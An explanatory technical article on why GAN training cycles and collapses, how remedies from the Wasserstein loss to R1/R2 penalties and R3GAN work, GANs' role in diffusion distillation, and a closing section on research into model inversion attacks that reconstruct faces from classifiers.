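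Suppose the generator starts at θ = 1 and the discriminator's slope starts at ψ = 0. The fakes lie to the right of the real data, which are at 0, so ψ rises and pushes the generator left. The slope keeps growing while θ is positive, so it is steepest when the generator reaches 0, and the generator overshoots. ψ starts to fall only after that, and by the time it changes sign the generator is far to the left. The real data don't affect the slope, because a real sample scores ψ · 0 = 0 whatever the slope is. If the generator starts exactly on the data, its fakes also score 0, so they don't flatten the slope either.

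Mescheder and colleagues proved that with simultaneous steps the distance from the solution grows at every step, at any learning rate. With the original GAN loss it grows more slowly than in *V* = *xy*, because *f* has a slope of only ½ near the solution, where 100 steps at η = 0.1 increase the distance by about 13%. In their experiments with alternating steps, the pair went round in stable cycles. Training with the non-saturating loss converges in the limit of infinitely small steps, but extremely slowly.

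The Dirac-GAN's one-point dataset is an extreme case. Mescheder and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Nagarajan and Kolter that, under suitable conditions, GANs that start near an equilibrium converge to it if both distributions have densities over the whole space and the steps are small enough. Photographs probably don't meet the density condition if, as Arjovsky and Bottou argued, they lie near a thin surface. Even data spread very narrowly around such a surface cause trouble, because training then circles the equilibrium much faster than it approaches it, and the learning rate needed for convergence can be too small to use. The Dirac-GAN therefore illustrates a real mechanism, but it doesn't show how often an image GAN will cycle. Goodfellow reported that in practice GANs often seem to oscillate, moving from one kind of sample to another without reaching an equilibrium.

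### Mode collapse

The 2014 paper called mode collapse "the Helvetica scenario". The current name refers to the modes of a distribution, which are its peaks or clusters. According to Goodfellow, total collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, with many images sharing the same colours or textures, or showing the same dog from different angles.

Training often fails for the same basic reason that a generator taking full steps swings between producing only barred sevens and only plain sevens. Each update treats the discriminator as fixed, and the loss scores each generated image separately, so nothing in it rewards variety. The generator's term of the value is lowest when the generator produces a highest-scoring image for every latent vector, so that every *D*(*G*(*z*)) equals the discriminator's highest score. If several images tie for that score, the generator can use any of them. Several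 papers had asserted this result before Barnett proved it explicitly. A single gradient step moves the generator toward this optimum but not all the way there.

Goodfellow describes the same problem as a confusion over the order of play. The 2014 theorem concerns min max *V*, where the discriminator responds to the generator and the best generator matches the data. In max min *V*, the generator responds to the discriminator and can put all its probability on one image. Gradient steps don't clearly favour either order. Barnett gives the example of a discriminator that outputs 0.5 for everything. Against it, a generator that makes a single image achieves a value of −log 4, the same as a perfect generator.

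When the generator produces one image too often, the discriminator learns to score it lower, so the generator moves on to another. *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) trained a small GAN on points from six tight clusters arranged in a circle. The standard GAN recovered only one cluster at a time and oscillated between them, so collapse and cycling were part of the same failure.

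A rival explanation is that the generator misses modes because of the divergence it minimises. Arjovsky and Bottou's result about −log *D* supports this, as does an experiment by Theis and colleagues in which an overly simple model trained to minimise the JSD left out part of the data. Goodfellow gave two arguments against it. First, GANs trained to approximately minimise KL(*p*<sub>data</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>g</sub>), which heavily penalises missing modes, still produced only a few. Second, GANs often produce fewer modes than their capacity allows, whereas minimising KL(*p*<sub>g</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>data</sub>) favours covering as many as the model can. These arguments make the divergence unlikely to be the main cause, though it may still contribute.

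### Counting the missing modes

The modes of a collection of photographs are hard to identify, as *Inclusive GAN* (2020) notes, so researchers count modes on artificial data. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) put one MNIST digit in each of an image's three colour channels, which gives 1,000 equally common combinations. It drew 25,600 images from each trained generator and counted a combination as found if it appeared at least once. A perfect generator would produce each combination about 26 times and almost certainly miss none. In this kind of test, usually called Stacked MNIST, a trained digit classifier identifies the combinations.

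*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* compares methods on Stacked MNIST, including those below. The KL column shows how far the generated combinations are from an even spread. The last column converts the KL into the number of combinations that a generator with the same KL would produce if it produced each equally often, which is 1,000 · e<sup>−KL</sup> if the logarithms are natural.

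| Generator | Combinations found | KL | Equivalent even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 99 | 3.40 | 33 |
| *VEEGAN* | 150 | 2.95 | 52 |
| StyleGAN2 | 940 | 0.42 | 657 |
| WGAN-GP | 959 | 0.73 | 482 |
| The 2025 model | 1,000 | 0.029 | 971 |

The DCGAN missed 901 of the 1,000 combinations, and its output was as concentrated as if it had used only 33. WGAN-GP found slightly more combinations than StyleGAN2 but used them less evenly, so counting combinations alone can be misleading.

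The numbers also depend heavily on the setup. *PacGAN* (2017) reports that its method found all 1,000 combinations in every trial, slightly more than the 992 listed in the 2025 comparison. *Bidirectional Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Gradient Estimation* (2020) followed the setup of the VEEGAN and PacGAN papers and found that every algorithm it tried covered all the modes, so it had to shrink the networks to make the test harder. *(α<sub>D</sub>,α<sub>G</sub>)-GANs* (2023) trained each setting with 100 random seeds and found that as the learning rate or training time increased, a standard GAN's coverage fell faster than that of its own variant. The classifier can also inflate the count, because it assigns even a garbled image to some combination. The experiments show that severe collapse happens, but a score of 99 describes one configuration of a DCGAN and shouldn't be generalized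 to the method as a whole.

### Which failures need two moving networks?

Cycling does. If the discriminator in *V* = *xy* stays at *y* = 1, the generator simply moves *x* downwards forever. More generally, gradient descent with small enough steps on a fixed loss lowers that loss every time, so it can't return to where it was before. (Large steps can still bounce back and forth across a valley, but that is an ordinary problem of step size.)

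Vanishing gradients and mode collapse can both occur when only the generator is updated, as when it is trained against a fixed classifier to find backdoor triggers. If the fixed network classifies every generated image with near certainty, a saturating loss gives the generator almost no gradient. Mode collapse can occur when one image scores highest, because that image is then the best output for every latent vector and no discriminator updates lower its score.

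### Measuring quality and coverage

A good generator makes realistic images that cover the full variety of the data. People can judge realism by looking at samples, and Barnett noted in 2018 that visual inspection was still one of the most prominent evaluation methods. But variety is hard to judge this way, because a grid of excellent faces doesn't show which kinds of face are missing.

The most common automatic measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It passes real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and takes 2,048 numbers from a late layer as a description of each image. It then summarises each set of descriptions by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers vary and how they vary together, and compares the summaries:

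FID = ‖μ<sub>real</sub> − μ<sub>gen</sub>‖² + Tr(Σ<sub>real</sub> + Σ<sub>gen</sub> − 2(Σ<sub>real</sub>Σ<sub>gen</sub>)<sup>1/2</sup>)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and the score is zero only when the means and covariances match. If each image is represented by a single number, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations.

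That simple case shows the main weakness of FID, which is that a single score can't distinguish poor coverage from poor quality. Suppose the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A nearly collapsed generator with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 has an FID of 0.9² = 0.81. A generator with the full variety of the data, but with every image off by 0.9, also has an FID of 0.81.

Precision and recall measure the quality and variety of generated images separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of real images, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the region of generated ones. A common way to estimate the region of real images is to draw a ball around each real image's numerical description, just large enough to reach its third-nearest real neighbour, and combine the balls. The same procedure on generated images gives the region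 for recall. If half the real sevens in a dataset have a bar through them, a generator that draws only good plain sevens has a precision near 1 and a recall near 0.5.

A generator that makes 90% plain sevens and 10% barred ones could score near 1 on both precision and recall, because recall measures whether the generator reaches a region, not how often. FID is sensitive to such imbalances, so the measures work better together. A single unusual real image can also inflate precision if its ball is very large. All three measures depend on the network used to describe the images, and differences missing from its descriptions don't affect the scores.

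### Why the loss curve doesn't show progress

A classifier's training can be stopped when its loss levels off, but a GAN's losses are harder to interpret because each network's loss depends on how good the other one is. The discriminator's objective is −log 4 both when the generator is perfect and when the discriminator has learned nothing. If it rises, the generator may have got worse or the discriminator may have improved.

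Training a fresh discriminator as well as possible before each measurement doesn't make its error a reliable measure of image quality. In Arjovsky and Bottou's experiment, the error went to zero both for a barely trained DCGAN and for one that made remarkably good images.

Cycling makes the curve even more misleading. As the pair in *V* = *xy* circles the solution, the value rises and falls. It passes through zero, its value at the solution, four times per turn, although the pair's distance from the solution never changes.

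## What makes training stable, and where are GANs used now?

Most remedies for these failures limit how steeply the discriminator's output can change as its input image changes. They differ in how they impose the limit and which failure they fix. Nearly all change the discriminator's training, so they are of little use when an already trained classifier takes the discriminator's place.

### The Wasserstein loss

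The JSD stays at its maximum until two distributions overlap, so it can't guide a generator whose images are all wrong but getting closer. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, replaced it with the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein-1 distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work that turns one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels:

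*W*(*p*<sub>data</sub>, *p*<sub>g</sub>) = min E[‖*x* − *y*‖]

The minimum runs over all ways of pairing real images *x* with generated images *y*. In the example of the two vertical segments, every point has to move sideways by θ, so *W* = θ, and *W* shrinks steadily as the segments approach each other.

For the two sevens, let *d* be the distance between the pixel values of the plain 7 and those of the barred one. A generator that makes 90% plain sevens has to convert 40% of its output to barred ones, so *W* = 0.4*d*.

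Nobody can search through all pairings of real and generated photographs, but a mathematical result called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality turns the minimum into a maximum that a neural network can approximate:

*W*(*p*<sub>data</sub>, *p*<sub>g</sub>) = max E<sub>real *x*</sub>[*f*(*x*)] − E<sub>random *z*</sub>[*f*(*G*(*z*))]

This maximum runs over all functions *f* that satisfy the Lipschitz condition with constant 1, which is

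|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ ‖*x* − *x*′‖ for every pair of images *x* and *x*′

In other words, the slope of *f* never exceeds 1. For the two sevens, the best *f* scores the barred 7 higher than the plain one by *d*, the most that the condition allows. If the plain 7 scores 0, the real images average 0.5*d* and the generated ones 0.1*d*, so the difference is 0.4*d*, as before.

In a Wasserstein GAN, or WGAN, a network called the critic replaces the discriminator and approximates *f*. It outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability. The Lipschitz condition prevents the critic from increasing the gap between its scores for real and generated images indefinitely by scaling them up. Under this condition, the best critic for the two segments has a constant slope of 1 between them, so the generator gets an equally strong gradient at any distance.

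This reverses the advice about training the discriminator. Arjovsky and Bottou had found that a nearly perfect discriminator leaves the generator with almost no gradient under the original loss. Arjovsky and colleagues recommended training the critic as close to its optimum as possible, because its gradient only becomes more reliable, and they used five critic updates for each generator update. They also argued that an optimal critic rules out mode collapse, because mode collapse arises when the generator responds to a fixed discriminator. Since the critic's loss estimates *W*, its curve should show training progress, unlike an ordinary GAN's loss curve. In their experiments on photographs of bedrooms, lower estimates corresponded to better samples.

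Five updates do not fully optimize the critic, so the argument about mode collapse holds only approximately in practice. WGAN-GP, a later version of WGAN, still missed some digit combinations in the Stacked MNIST comparison.

### From weight clipping to a gradient penalty

The remaining problem was how to enforce the Lipschitz condition on a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every weight of the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update. Bounding the weights keeps the critic's slope below some constant, which only rescales *W*. They called clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". A wide clipping range means the weights take a long time to reach their limits, while a narrow one can make the gradient vanish in a critic with many layers. They kept clipping because it was simple and worked well enough, and invited others to find a better method.

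Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) confirmed the problem in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*. They trained a 12-layer critic with clipping limits of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and in each case its gradient either grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. Clipping also pushed the weights towards the two ends of the permitted range and produced critics too simple to capture the shape of the data.

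Their alternative adds a gradient penalty to the critic's loss:

E<sub>random *z*</sub>[*D*(*G*(*z*))] − E<sub>real *x*</sub>[*D*(*x*)] + λ E[(‖∇*D*(*x̂*)‖ − 1)²]

Here ∇*D*(*x̂*) is the critic's gradient with respect to the image, *x̂* is a random point on the straight line between a real image and a generated one, and λ is 10. The penalty pulls the slope towards 1 because the optimal critic has that slope along the lines between real and generated images when they are paired to minimize the average distance between them. Training uses random pairs instead, so the theory only motivates the penalty, and the main evidence for it is that it worked in practice.

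There is good evidence that the gradient penalty makes training more stable. Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 variations on the DCGAN at random, with different depths, widths and non-linear functions. They trained each one both as a standard GAN and with the gradient penalty, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They measured the results by the Inception score, which is high when a classifier labels each generated image confidently and the labels vary across the set. With the gradient penalty, 189 architectures passed a threshold of 5, compared with 42 as standard GANs. At a threshold of 7, close to the 7.24 of an ordinary DCGAN, the counts were 109 and 6. They warned that their set of architectures wasn't a representative sample.

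The penalty mainly made training more reliable. Image quality was about the same as a standard GAN's with an equivalent architecture, and training on CIFAR-10 took longer than with a DCGAN.

### Spectral normalisation

A gradient penalty limits the slope only near the points where training samples it, and those points move whenever the generator changes. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed a limit that applies everywhere. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights *A*. The spectral norm of the matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector:

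σ(*A*) = max ‖*Ah*‖ / ‖*h*‖

The usual non-linear functions don't stretch distances, so the slope of the whole discriminator can't exceed the product of its layers' spectral norms. Ten layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, could have a slope as high as 1,024. Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weight matrix by its spectral norm, which lowers the bound to 1.

Calculating σ exactly at every update would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues estimate it by power iteration. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction that the matrix stretches most. One iteration per update is enough because the weights change little between updates. The gradient penalty takes more computation because it needs another full forward and backward pass through the network.

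Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 4 and another by 2. After normalisation the factors are 1 and 0.5, so the discriminator can still use both features. Miyato and colleagues argue that a clipped matrix, by contrast, stretches most when it stretches only one direction, so the discriminator may end up comparing real and generated images on very few features.

Spectral normalisation also works without the Wasserstein loss. Miyato and colleagues mostly used the ordinary discriminator loss with −log *D* for the generator. The limit then applies to the discriminator's logit, which can differ between a real image and a fake by no more than the distance between the two images. The discriminator therefore can't become nearly certain about fakes that are very close to real images, which is where Arjovsky and Bottou expected the gradient to vanish. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a third collection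 of photographs, spectral normalisation produced images as good as or better than those from earlier techniques. High learning rates could destabilise training with the gradient penalty, but not easily with spectral normalisation.

### Separate learning rates

The 2014 convergence argument requires the discriminator to stay close to optimal while the generator changes. One way to keep it there is to give the discriminator extra updates. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017), which also introduced FID, instead gives each network its own learning rate. If the generator changes slowly enough, the discriminator can adapt to each new kind of fake before the generator produces another.

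When the generator and discriminator have separate learning rates, training can be proved to converge, under certain conditions, to a local Nash equilibrium, a point where neither network can lower its own loss by slightly changing its own parameters. Both learning rates must shrink over time, and the generator's must shrink faster, until it is negligible next to the discriminator's. The proof also requires smooth gradients, which excludes networks that use the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The discriminator must also settle on a best response to each generator, and this response must change smoothly as the generator changes.

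The Dirac-GAN violates the last condition. When its generator is to the right of the data, a steeper discriminator is always better, so no best slope exists. The slope should also change sign once the generator crosses to the left. Mescheder and colleagues found that separate learning rates did not make the Dirac-GAN converge. On real datasets, Heusel and colleagues reported that separate rates gave better results than ordinary training for both DCGANs and WGANs with a gradient penalty. But they chose the rates by experiment, and noted that the generator's rate could sometimes be larger. So the theorem explains why separate rates might help but gives little guidance on setting them.

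### Penalties that stop the cycling

The Wasserstein loss doesn't stop the cycling either. For the Dirac-GAN, it gives the game *V* = *xy* with the discriminator's slope ψ confined between −1 and 1. The best slope is 1 when the generator's output θ is positive and −1 when θ is negative. But the gradient for ψ is θ itself, which is close to zero at the crossing, so the slope changes most slowly when it should reverse. Mescheder and colleagues proved that a WGAN with a fixed number of critic updates generally fails to converge here. The gradient penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues fails too, because it pulls the slope towards 1 even when the generator is perfect and should stay where it is.

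Mescheder and colleagues therefore used penalties that pull the slope towards zero:

*R*<sub>1</sub> = (γ/2) E<sub>real *x*</sub>[‖∇*D*(*x*)‖²]
*R*<sub>2</sub> = (γ/2) E<sub>random *z*</sub>[‖∇*D*(*G*(*z*))‖²]

*R*<sub>1</sub> penalises the discriminator's slope at real images, and *R*<sub>2</sub> penalises it at generated ones. The number γ sets their strength. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ everywhere, so both penalties equal γψ²/2. With simultaneous steps in the game *V* = *xy*, the updates become

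θ<sub>new</sub> = θ − ηψ
ψ<sub>new</sub> = ψ + η(θ − γψ)

The eigenvalues of this update determine whether the pair approaches the solution. With γ = 1 and η = 0.1, they are 0.95 ± 0.087*i*, and their squared modulus is

1 − ηγ + η² = 1 − 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.91

Without the penalty it was 1.01. The pair still circles the solution, but in the long run its distance from the solution shrinks by a factor of √0.91, about 0.954, at each step. The first step from θ = 1 and ψ = 0 still leads slightly outwards, because the penalty has no effect while the slope is zero. After 100 steps, the distance is below 1% of its starting value.

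Near the solution, the original GAN loss has half the slope of *V* = *xy*, so the circling disappears at exactly γ = 1. A stronger penalty isn't always better. With γ = 10 in *V* = *xy*, the pair no longer circles, but its distance from the solution falls by only about 1% per step, because the penalty flattens the discriminator so much that the generator has little gradient to follow.

Mescheder and colleagues extended the analysis from this toy example to general GANs. The table gives their results for training that starts near an equilibrium. The middle column covers distributions with densities over the whole space, and the last column also allows for data that lie on a thin surface, as photographs probably do.

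| Method | Densities over the whole space | Thin surfaces allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Converges | Can fail |
| WGAN with weight clipping | Can fail | Can fail |
| WGAN with gradient penalty | Can fail | Can fail |
| DRAGAN, another penalty not centred on zero | Converges | Can fail |
| Random noise added to the images | Converges | Converges |
| Consensus optimisation, an earlier method from Mescheder's group | Converges | Converges |
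| *R*<sub>1</sub> or *R*<sub>2</sub> | Converges | Converges |

For *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub>, the theorem assumes small learning rates and a generator that can reproduce the data exactly. It doesn't cover early training, when the generator is far from the data. A method that can fail to converge may also still work well in practice, as Mescheder and colleagues acknowledged WGANs with a gradient penalty had. In their experiments, training without a penalty soon led to mode collapse on large image datasets, while *R*<sub>1</sub> allowed stable training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

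### R3GAN

By the early 2020s, successful GANs combined a penalty such as *R*<sub>1</sub> with a long list of tricks that few people could justify. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, asked whether a better loss would make the tricks unnecessary. Their model, R3GAN, uses a relativistic loss, which Jolicoeur-Martineau had introduced in 2018:

*V*(*D*, *G*) = E<sub>real *x*, random *z*</sub>[*f*(*D*(*G*(*z*)) − *D*(*x*))], with *f*(*t*) = −log(1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>)

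As in the Dirac-GAN, a higher score means an image is more likely to be fake, and the discriminator raises *V* while the generator lowers it. The ordinary loss scores each fake separately, so the generator can succeed by pushing all its images just past a single boundary, wherever that is easiest. The relativistic loss compares each fake with a real image, and all the real images are used in the comparison. Huang and colleagues cite a proof by Sun and others that the ordinary loss has exponentially many bad local minima of this kind, and that the relativistic loss has none that correspond to missing modes.

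Gradient steps can fail to reach the good minimum even when there are no bad ones. In the Dirac-GAN, the real sample always scores zero, so subtracting its score changes nothing, and the relativistic game circles the solution exactly as the original does. Huang and colleagues therefore added both the *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> penalties, and proved that either one is enough for training to converge when it starts near the solution.

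*R*<sub>1</sub> alone was not enough to stabilize training far from the solution. They trained a small network on Stacked MNIST with four versions of the loss. With only *R*<sub>1</sub>, both the ordinary and the relativistic loss diverged early, and changing γ from 0.1 to 100 didn't help the relativistic loss. In each failure, the discriminator's gradient exploded on generated images, where *R*<sub>1</sub> has no direct effect. With both penalties, training was stable under either loss. The ordinary loss then found 693 of the 1,000 combinations, with a KL of 0.927, and the relativistic loss found all 1,000, with a KL of 0.078. In this test, the penalties fixed the instability and the relativistic loss fixed most of the missing modes. But this was one small network on one artificial dataset, and Mescheder and colleagues had trained large image GANs with *R*<sub>1</sub> alone.

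The rest of the paper rebuilds StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, on a dataset of faces at 256 by 256 pixels. The original scored an FID of 7.52 after a fixed amount of training. Removing its tricks raised this to 12.46, and the new loss lowered it only to 11.65. Replacing the old network design with a modern one brought it down to 7.05, so most of the gain came from the architecture. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made the new architecture possible. This is plausible, but they didn't test the new architecture with the old loss in this sequence of experiments.

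With longer training and tuned settings, R3GAN reached the FIDs below. The numbers in brackets show how many times the diffusion model runs its network to make one image, whereas a GAN runs its generator once.

| Dataset | R3GAN | Best other GAN without pretraining | Best diffusion model listed | StyleGAN-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 2.42 | 2.48 (35) | 1.85 |
| Faces, 64 × 64 | 1.95 | 2.52 | 2.39 (79) | – |
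| Faces, 256 × 256 | 2.75 | 3.78 | 4.98 (200) | 2.19 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 1.27 | 12.3 | 2.87 (1,000) | 1.10 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 2.09 | 4.06 | 2.23 (79) | 1.52 |

StyleGAN-XL has lower FID scores, but its discriminator and FID both use networks pretrained on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this overlap lowered FID without making the images look better to people.

R3GAN's coverage, measured by recall, was less impressive than its FID. On ImageNet at 64 by 64, its recall was 0.59, below the roughly 0.63 of many diffusion models but above the 0.48 of BigGAN-deep, an older GAN. On CIFAR-10, its recall was 0.57, well above StyleGAN-XL's 0.47. Huang and colleagues did not test it on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text. Other researchers have since used it on small medical datasets, such as the embryo images in *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing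 R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025).

### GANs against diffusion models

Diffusion models, the main alternative to GANs, learn to remove noise from images. To make a new image, they start from pure noise and remove it over many steps. Their training doesn't use a competing network, so it avoids the cycling between two networks, but each step of generation requires a full run of a large network.

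GANs once had a clear speed advantage, but it has narrowed. R3GAN's scores from January 2025 looked strong partly because it needed only one run of the network per image. In May, *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reported an FID of 1.29 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, also in one run, which was better than most diffusion models that take up to 250 steps. In October, *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (2026) reported even lower FIDs at both model sizes where it compared the two methods. R3GAN has no score at this resolution, so the results don't show how it would compare.

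FID has also become harder to trust for comparing models, because generators can be trained to minimise Fréchet distances directly. *AdvFD* (2026) builds on a method that does this, so it also evaluates its generators with three image encoders not used in training.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, judge that large text-to-image GANs remain competitive in sharpness and speed but trail diffusion models in variety and in how well users can control the image with a prompt. But adversarial losses are still common inside diffusion systems. Many of these systems generate a compressed version of the image, then use a separate decoder to convert it to pixels. This decoder is usually trained against a discriminator to prevent blur.

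### Making diffusion models faster

An ordinary diffusion model produces much worse images if it skips most of its steps. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) measured an FID (lower is better) of 20.14 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 with 25 steps and 186.03 with one. Distillation trains a copy of the model, the student, to do in one or a few steps what the original does in many. In adversarial distillation, a discriminator compares the student's images with real ones. *One-Forcing* (2026) traces the method from one-step images in 2024 to one-step video from text in 2025, and then video generated frame by frame in real time.

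Most such methods combine the adversarial loss with others, because training with it alone had been unstable and had produced images that followed their prompts poorly. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) made it work alone. Its student starts with the weights of a diffusion model, and its critic processes images through a frozen, pretrained encoder. On 10,000 images from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the one-step student of the model SDXL reached an FID of 11.03, better than SDXL itself with many steps. In the paper's own runs, the student matched the best FID of a leading competing method, DMD2, with less than a ninth of the computing time. Because the critic relies on a pretrained encoder, the student's FID may somewhat overstate its image quality, as StyleGAN-XL's did.

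This system uses the older remedies throughout. Its critic is a Transformer, a design that relates different parts of an image to one another. A plain version collapsed during training, which spectral normalisation and other limits on the critic's slope prevented. Li and colleagues also had to adapt *R*<sub>1</sub>, because their critic gives each image many scores instead of one. They penalise the slope of every score, whereas the usual approach penalises only the slope of the average. If one score rises steeply in some direction and another falls equally steeply, the average stays flat and the usual penalty misses both slopes.

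Another instability appeared only in long runs. Li and colleagues randomly mix the encoder's features before passing them to the critic, so that it can't rely on a few dominant ones. With one fixed mixture, the FID improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly got worse, and standard remedies for an overfitted discriminator made little difference. The average gap between the critic's scores for real and generated images was still about 5 points on the mixture used in training, but about 0 on a new one. Both the critic and the generator had adapted to the fixed mixture. Because the gap on that mixture stayed large while the images got worse, the critic's scores didn't reveal the decline. Drawing a new mixture every 5,000 steps prevented it.

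Video models have similar trouble at the start of training. *AAD-1* (2026), which generates video in one step per section, found adversarial training unstable from scratch. It adds a warm-up phase that brings the student's output close enough to real video for the discriminator to provide useful gradients. This fits Arjovsky and Bottou's account of why gradients vanish when real and generated images are easy to tell apart. *Towards One-step Causal Video Generation via Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2025) uses R3GAN's relativistic loss, with a discriminator that compares a student's output after *n* steps with its output after *n* + 1. *MoGAN* (2025) gives its discriminator the motion between frames instead of the frames, to make movement more realistic.

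### Adding detail without removing steps

An adversarial loss can also improve a diffusion model that keeps all its steps. Lin and colleagues took two trained models that generate pixels directly and continued training them with a discriminator as well as the original loss. They applied the adversarial loss only at the less noisy steps, where the overall layout is already settled. One of the models, DeCo, reached an FID of 28.59 and a recall of 0.406, compared with 33.27 and 0.361 after equally long training without the discriminator. Adversarial training usually lowers recall, but here the original loss continued to constrain the model, and the discriminator mainly added missing fine texture. Using a filter to sharpen images generated without adversarial training until they had the same amount of fine detail improved the FID only to 32.3.

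The same procedure did not improve two models that generate compressed images by a comparable amount. Lin and colleagues attribute much of this to the frozen decoder that turns the compressed image into pixels. When they made small changes to the compressed image in one of these models, the effect on fine detail was 3.5 to 11 times weaker than in a model that outputs pixels directly.

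## How does a trained generator reconstruct the data behind a classifier?

Once a generator is trained, anyone can search its latent vectors for an image that another network scores highly. If that network is a classifier trained on private photographs, the resulting image can show what the people in them look like. The generator acts as a *prior*, a built-in assumption about what a plausible image looks like. The method clearly extracts some information from face classifiers, but the amount is disputed because most published success rates come from a test that also counts many failed reconstructions as successes.

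### Inversion without a generator

The simplest form of model inversion freezes the classifier and adjusts an image until the classifier assigns it to a chosen class with high confidence. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) applied this method to face classifiers trained on seven greyscale photographs of each of 40 people. It starts from a blank image and uses gradient descent to reduce 1 − *C*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*), where *C*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*) is the classifier's confidence that image *x* shows person *k*.

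Paid workers then looked at each reconstruction and either picked the person from five photographs or answered that none matched. Guessing would succeed just under 20% of the time. For softmax regression, a classifier with a single layer, 75% of the answers were correct, and workers identified up to 87% of the people who were among the photographs. A network with one hidden layer gave only a faint outline of a face, and one with two gave a blur, although both classified real faces more accurately than softmax regression.

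The single-layer model leaks so much because its weights are made of photographs. It has one weight per pixel for each person, *w*<sub>*k*</sub>, and the gradient that the search follows is

∇<sub>*x*</sub> log *C*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*) = *w*<sub>*k*</sub> − Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *C*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*) *w*<sub>*j*</sub>

This is the person's weights minus an average of everyone's. During training, each step adds a multiple of every photograph of person *k* to *w*<sub>*k*</sub> and subtracts multiples of the other photographs. If the weights start at zero, *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is therefore a weighted sum of training photographs, and the search produces an image of what distinguishes this person's photographs from the rest.

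A deep network contains no such template. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) ran the same kind of pixel search on three deep face classifiers. The search produced meaningless patterns, which the classifiers still assigned to the intended people. Training only teaches a classifier to score faces. The search makes whichever small changes to thousands of pixels raise the score fastest, whether or not the result looks like a face.

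Other methods constrain the search without a generator. Earlier pixel methods penalised noisy images, but users had to tune the penalties for each network, according to Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022). Their method, *Plug-In Inversion*, instead randomly alters the image during the search, and it produced usable images from several kinds of network trained on ImageNet. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes DeepInversion, which adjusts an image until the activations it produces match averages that some networks store in their batch-normalisation layers. Unlike a generator trained on faces, these constraints favour natural-looking images in general rather than faces in particular.

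### Searching latent vectors instead of pixels

Zhang and colleagues first trained a Wasserstein GAN on public photographs of other people. They then froze it and searched for the latent vector *z* that minimises

*L*(*z*) = −*D*(*G*(*z*)) − λ log *C*<sub>*k*</sub>(*G*(*z*))

The first term rewards images that the GAN's critic scores as realistic. The second rewards images that the target classifier assigns to person *k*, and λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

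Searching over *z* changes which parts of the classifier's gradient have any effect. By the chain rule,

∇<sub>*z*</sub>*L* = *J*<sup>T</sup> ∇<sub>*x*</sub>*L*

where *J* is a matrix that gives the response of each pixel of *G*(*z*) to each latent number. Take an image of two pixels and a generator that always gives both the same brightness, *G*(*z*) = (*z*, *z*). Suppose the score would rise fastest if the pixels changed in the direction (3, −1), brightening the first and darkening the second. The generator can't do that. The gradient for *z* is 3 − 1 = 2, so the search brightens both. In effect, the generator splits (3, −1) into (1, 1) and (2, −2) and discards the second part. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, cite a finding by Peng and colleagues that inversion succeeds more readily when more of the classifier's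 gradient survives this filtering.

*GAN inversion* is a related search that starts from a given image *x* and looks for the latent vector *z* that reproduces it, for example by minimising ‖*G*(*z*) − *x*‖². The user can compare the result with *x*. Model inversion starts from a class label alone, so there is no original image to compare with. GAN inversion of a barred seven should return that barred seven, while model inversion of the class "7" may return any seven that the classifier accepts.

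Zhang and colleagues tested their search on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The target classifiers were trained to recognize 1,000 people, none of whom appeared in the generator's training data. A separate classifier, the evaluator, checked whether each result showed the intended person. The table gives the evaluator's accuracy on the results of three methods.

| Target network | Pixel search | Public data only | Latent search |
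|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| face.evoLVe | 0% | 0% | 46% |

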